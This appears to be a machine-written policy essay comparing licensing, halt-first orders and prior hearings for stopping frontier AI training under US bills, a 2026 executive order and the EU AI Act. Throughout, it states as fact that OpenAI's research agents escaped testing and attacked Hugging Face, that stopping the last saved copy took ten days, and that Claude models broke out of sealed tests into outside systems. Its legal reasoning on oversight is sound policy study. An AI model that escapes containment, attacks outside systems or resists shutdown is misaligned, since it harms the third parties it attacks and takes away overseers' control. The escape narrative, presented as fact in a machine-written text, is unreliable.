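The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee by September 17, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December.

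The midterm elections changed those plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns the deadlines in section 8, though wider incident reporting could give the Secretary more warning.

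If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it dies. A sponsor would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and committees would start over. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported 11 cosponsors from both parties in November, so a reintroduced bill would start with some support.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A version without Republican support would therefore have little chance of becoming law, so Obernolte's support still matters.

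The same law firm describes another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. This requirement could reduce the time developers need to comply with a shutdown order, since OpenAI needed ten days in July to find and stop the last saved copy of its research models. But the bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown only when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, after the warning time has passed.

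### Thirty days of voluntary access

The executive order of June 2 took effect without action by Congress. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order told agencies to create a framework under which developers can let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

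Participation is voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. If government testers found a dangerous skill on day 20, they could ask the developer to wait, but officials would need some other power to force it to. They used one such power, export controls, on Fable 5 ten days after the order.

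The 30 days are mainly useful because the government may get evidence earlier. Outside testing of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 began between seven and 28 days before release. The new period also ends before trusted partners get the model, and they may get it weeks before the public does.

Thirty days is shorter than the 40 that the FRONTIER Act allows for an application, hearing and decision. Even if the testers found the danger on the first day, a prior hearing on the Act's timetable would end after the partners had the model. The 90 days in the draft would have left enough time for the hearing, but most models don't stay in first place that long.

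The government can also use the time to fix software that a model might attack. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a clearinghouse, again voluntary for companies, that coordinates efforts to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. If a new model found a hundred serious flaws in common software, fixing them before release could make a halt unnecessary. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, some agency deadlines under the order fell as late as August 1. The Fable 5 dispute had ended by then.

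Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take another 30. According to MeriTalk, the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

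In the 120-day illustration, a developer that handed over the model at the end of pretraining on day 90 would keep its release date if the review took 30 days, but would have to wait until day 150 if the review took 60 days. The review covers only release, so it would not have applied to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

By late November no federal bill of this kind had passed. The voluntary measures listed in Tam's *United States* include the government's cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. The mandatory duties come from states. Since January 2026, for example, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

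### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act is already law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, or restrict its availability on the EU market. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

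Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings it under stricter rules for "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, and six of the ten models in the earlier table exceed the EU threshold.

A case can begin with an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model through an interface or its source code. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. That power would have helped the EPA, which could not enforce AMVAC's promise to stop selling Dacthal.

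The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, the dialogue or the decision. It leaves detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines to implementing rules. A provider could keep a case open for a long time, while still selling the model, by answering every question carefully and offering a new promise each month.

Article 94 of the EU AI Act applies the right to be heard from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product safety checks. The company must have at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, unless the case is too urgent to wait. If the authority acts first, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

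Ten working days is about two weeks. Adding five days to open the case and three for compliance makes 22 days, which in the illustration would leave the Commission 53 days before release for its evaluation and decision. With only six days' warning, as in the GPT-5 example, the Commission would have needed the urgency exception. The ten days are also a minimum, so an official who wanted to avoid a mistake could allow more.

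The AI Act gives the Commission no separate power to order interim measures over general-purpose models, while the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides one for urgent cases. The Commission has to rely on the AI Act's exception for urgency. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, it may first need an evaluation that shows a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can challenge the measure before the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it.

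Article 93 of the EU AI Act refers to the market and does not mention training runs. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor in Texas. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never for sale, so the Commission probably could not have stopped it.

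## Who should bear the delay: licensing first, halting first or a short prior hearing

Under any law, a delay while officials decide burdens someone, since stopping training takes time from the developer that it may never recover and letting it continue leaves people outside the company to bear the risk. Proposals for AI differ over who should bear the delay, which is most likely to grow when the party that gains from it also sets the pace. The table compares four positions on this point.

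| Position | Does the work continue meanwhile? | Who gains from an extra day? | Who mostly sets the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training or release | No | Rivals that already have a licence | The agency |
| Halt first, then a quick hearing | No | Rivals | The agency |
| Short prior hearing on one question | Yes | The developer | The developer, which holds the evidence |
| Full prior hearing | Yes | The developer | Both sides, through requests for documents and more time |

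An agency doesn't profit from delay, but it loses little from it, because people blame officials more readily for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a safe one.

### A licence before training or release

In June 2026, two days before Anthropic received the letter about Fable 5, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this with how the FAA regulates aircraft. The developer would have to delay only the release and could continue training and internal use.

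*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a wider system that it calls approval regulation. A developer would need the government's permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer it to customers online, and would have to make the case for the model's safety before development began.

The main objection to licensing first is that a product could be outdated before it is licensed. If licensing took six months, a developer releasing updates at the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-5 could have three newer versions ready before the licence arrived. Nuclear licensing, one of the models Mark and Scher suggest, takes much longer than six months.

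The agency would also have to write its tests into rules before licensing anyone. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and a second review of up to 90 days. Together these could take up to 240 days, plus the time needed to draft the rules.

A separate law on federal paperwork could add a delay whenever the agency changed its standard questions to developers. Mark and Scher put this delay at up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days counting the White House's final review. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from all these steps. An exemption would save months, but it would also remove the public comments that might reveal a badly designed test.

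A licence based on a training plan goes out of date when the plan changes, and developers often adjust a run after seeing early results. Mark and Scher cite research in which training language models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. If a narrow change can have wide effects, an agency could not safely approve every minor-looking amendment without review, and each review could add another delay.

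Licensing also reintroduces the prior hearing if the agency later wants to end a licence it has granted. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be liable. Mark and Scher conclude that a court might require a similar hearing before the government ended an AI licence, unless the danger was too imminent to wait.

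One proposal is to let licences lapse unless the developer renews them in time, so that no developer has a permanent claim to one. For this to work, Congress would have to exempt AI licences from section 558(c), which keeps a licence in force while a timely renewal application is pending.

It may be better to license in stages, as the FDA does with drugs. The agency could require separate approvals for pretraining, for reinforcement learning in which the model uses tools, and for release. If new evidence appeared during pretraining, the agency could refuse the next approval instead of revoking the current one, and the developer would have a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

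The agency would still control the pace, though free-speech law might limit how slowly it could act. American courts are wary of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that stop people from speaking until officials permit it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine against prior restraints applies to AI models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms and the text that people produce with a model, but not the weights.

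If the doctrine did apply, a licensing law would have to set clear standards and provide for prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify any refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to license a film or go to court within a brief period fixed in advance. An AI agency bound by that rule could not leave an application unanswered for months.

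Courts do not require these safeguards for rules that apply regardless of what people say, such as permits for events in a public park. The government could argue that a test for hacking skills is such a rule. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to plan for the stricter treatment anyway, and a fixed deadline would be sensible even if no court required one.

Licensing has had little political success so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

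### Halting first and hearing the developer quickly

After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that models get better at breaking free of their controls as they become more capable. The AI Kill Switch Act allows a forced shutdown only after a catastrophic incident, so the FRONTIER Act is the clearer example of halting first.

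Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI models, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more tools to use before a catastrophe is imminent. An early order to fix one weakness would harm a developer much less than a late order to stop everything, so officials could issue it with less evidence.

The strongest objection is that officials can make mistakes or punish companies they dislike. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the Fable 5 shutdown was worse than a formal licensing system in this respect. Londoño also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but points out that a system set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

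There were grounds for suspicion in that case. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, and his department was already fighting Anthropic in court. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the order a reluctant last resort. Both accounts could be partly true, and outsiders could not judge between them without published evidence.

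The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) raises similar concerns from the left. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The think tank warns that officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

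An informal restriction can have no deadline, as the limit on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the limited preview, but no rule would have prevented a 60-day wait. Lau and colleagues report that Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

Both think tanks' criticisms leave room for halting first under a proper statute. Londoño wants Congress to set clear limits and checks. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict a model temporarily, provided that the law requires disclosure, gives courts a role and perhaps lets Congress override the order. An override would rarely come in time to save a 90-day run, so the developer would depend mainly on the courts.

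Courts may also insist on a short, narrow order. Mark and Scher warn that an outright ban on development could come close to the kind of prior restraint that judges almost never allow. The government would then have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court did stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on publishing weights could fail in the same way if a rival released an equally capable model.

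Once a halt is in force, the agency has little reason to hurry unless the order lapses after a fixed period, as under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could stop the developer from stalling until the order lapses by not counting any days of delay that the developer requests. If the developer requested a week to prepare its experts, the order would last a week longer.

### A short prior hearing on one question

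A government could also hear the developer before ordering a halt, but limit the hearing to a few days and one narrow question, such as whether the evidence is credible. The official would decide whether an agent left its test environment, or whether a test gave the reported result. A fuller hearing on how dangerous the model is would follow while the halt was in force.

The closest published proposal is the framework that Anthropic (2026) released alongside Amodei's essay. It lists several ways to limit an agency's power to block a model. One option would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. It would have to show one of four things:

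1. the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
3. the evaluator had too little time or access;
4. the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Another option would require the agency to sue, using a faster court procedure or a temporary order if catastrophe was imminent. A temporary order would end after a set period unless the court upheld it. A judge could probably decide many of these cases within days, because they concern what a developer or evaluator did or wrote. The framework's blocking power covers only models in deployment, so a law would have to extend it to training.

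The main difficulty is that the evidence is technical and the developer holds most of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment began on February 16, and METR published the report 92 days later, on May 19. Even with the companies' cooperation, the work took about as long as a training run, though it covered four companies and a broad subject.

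Even an accurate test result may be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable when researchers test whole systems or groups of agents. A five-day hearing could therefore establish that an agent had broken into a server, but not what the model would do next.

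Evaluators who already worked inside the company could prepare much of the record in advance. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators would know the systems and could start checking a report the day it came in.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The company also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security executive objected that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people might still be enough to investigate a single incident,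 which is all a short hearing would need.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved copies of the model, records of its work and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. If a regulator asked whether an agent had escaped during that run, METR would already have much of the evidence. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, longer than most frontier runs of known length.

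In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that these agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak to only some of its staff. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce, another evaluator, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a hearing before release would often concern such models.

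A law could solve part of this problem by requiring evaluators to give the regulator a confidential copy of their findings. Getting employees to speak freely would be harder. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is correct, the firings may discourage other employees from speaking freely.

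An evaluator's independence matters even more when its record could stop a training run. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its work but depends on developers for access. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

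With a good record ready, opening the case might take one day instead of five. If the hearing then took five days and compliance three, the halt would be complete nine days after the first report. In the earlier illustration, that would be day 54, more than two months before release. After the July 5 incident at OpenAI, the halt would have been complete on July 14, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

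The law could require the developer to suspend the disputed activity until the official ruled, so that the developer gained nothing from delay. It could also make the halt automatic if the developer withheld its logs. A five-day suspension is itself a brief halt, but it would cover only one activity, and even suspending the whole run would cost little more than a week of idle computers.

### Keeping the full prior hearing

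The remaining position is that the developer should be free to continue until the government proves its case at a full hearing. Supporters can argue that a training run is only computation in a data centre and does not by itself injure anyone outside. They can also point out that companies have paused their own work when something went wrong. *Bell v. Burson* gives the position some legal support, and a full hearing is the best protection against a serious mistake.

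President Trump has used the argument about voluntary restraint to oppose regulation in general, not to defend hearings. CNBC reports that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". If the government has no power to halt a run, the developer can keep training for at least as long as it could during a full hearing.

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows how voluntary pauses could become more dependable. A developer would pause if its model failed certain tests and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, from a purely voluntary one that depends on public pressure to one in which the law requires both the tests and the pause. In another, several developers agree to pause if a shared auditor finds that any of their models has failed.

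A model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models at Anthropic also got out of supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of outside organisations.

Voluntary pauses are also least dependable when the company and the government disagree. OpenAI stopped its training in September because it accepted there was a danger, but Anthropic did not accept that Fable 5 posed a serious danger and refused to withdraw it. Anthropic may have been right, but a power to halt matters most in disputes like this.

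A full prior hearing is also the worst option in terms of who gains from delay, because the developer can lengthen the case while the public bears the added risk and cannot control the timetable.

The argument for a full hearing is stronger during pretraining, when the model is learning from data and usually has no tools to act with. A hearing could run alongside pretraining if the law barred the developer from giving the model tools, letting employees use it or publishing its weights until the official ruled. The developer could keep training during the hearing and would lose no time if the ruling came before pretraining ended. If the ruling came later, the developer would have to wait to use or release the model, so it would have a strong incentive to finish the hearing quickly.
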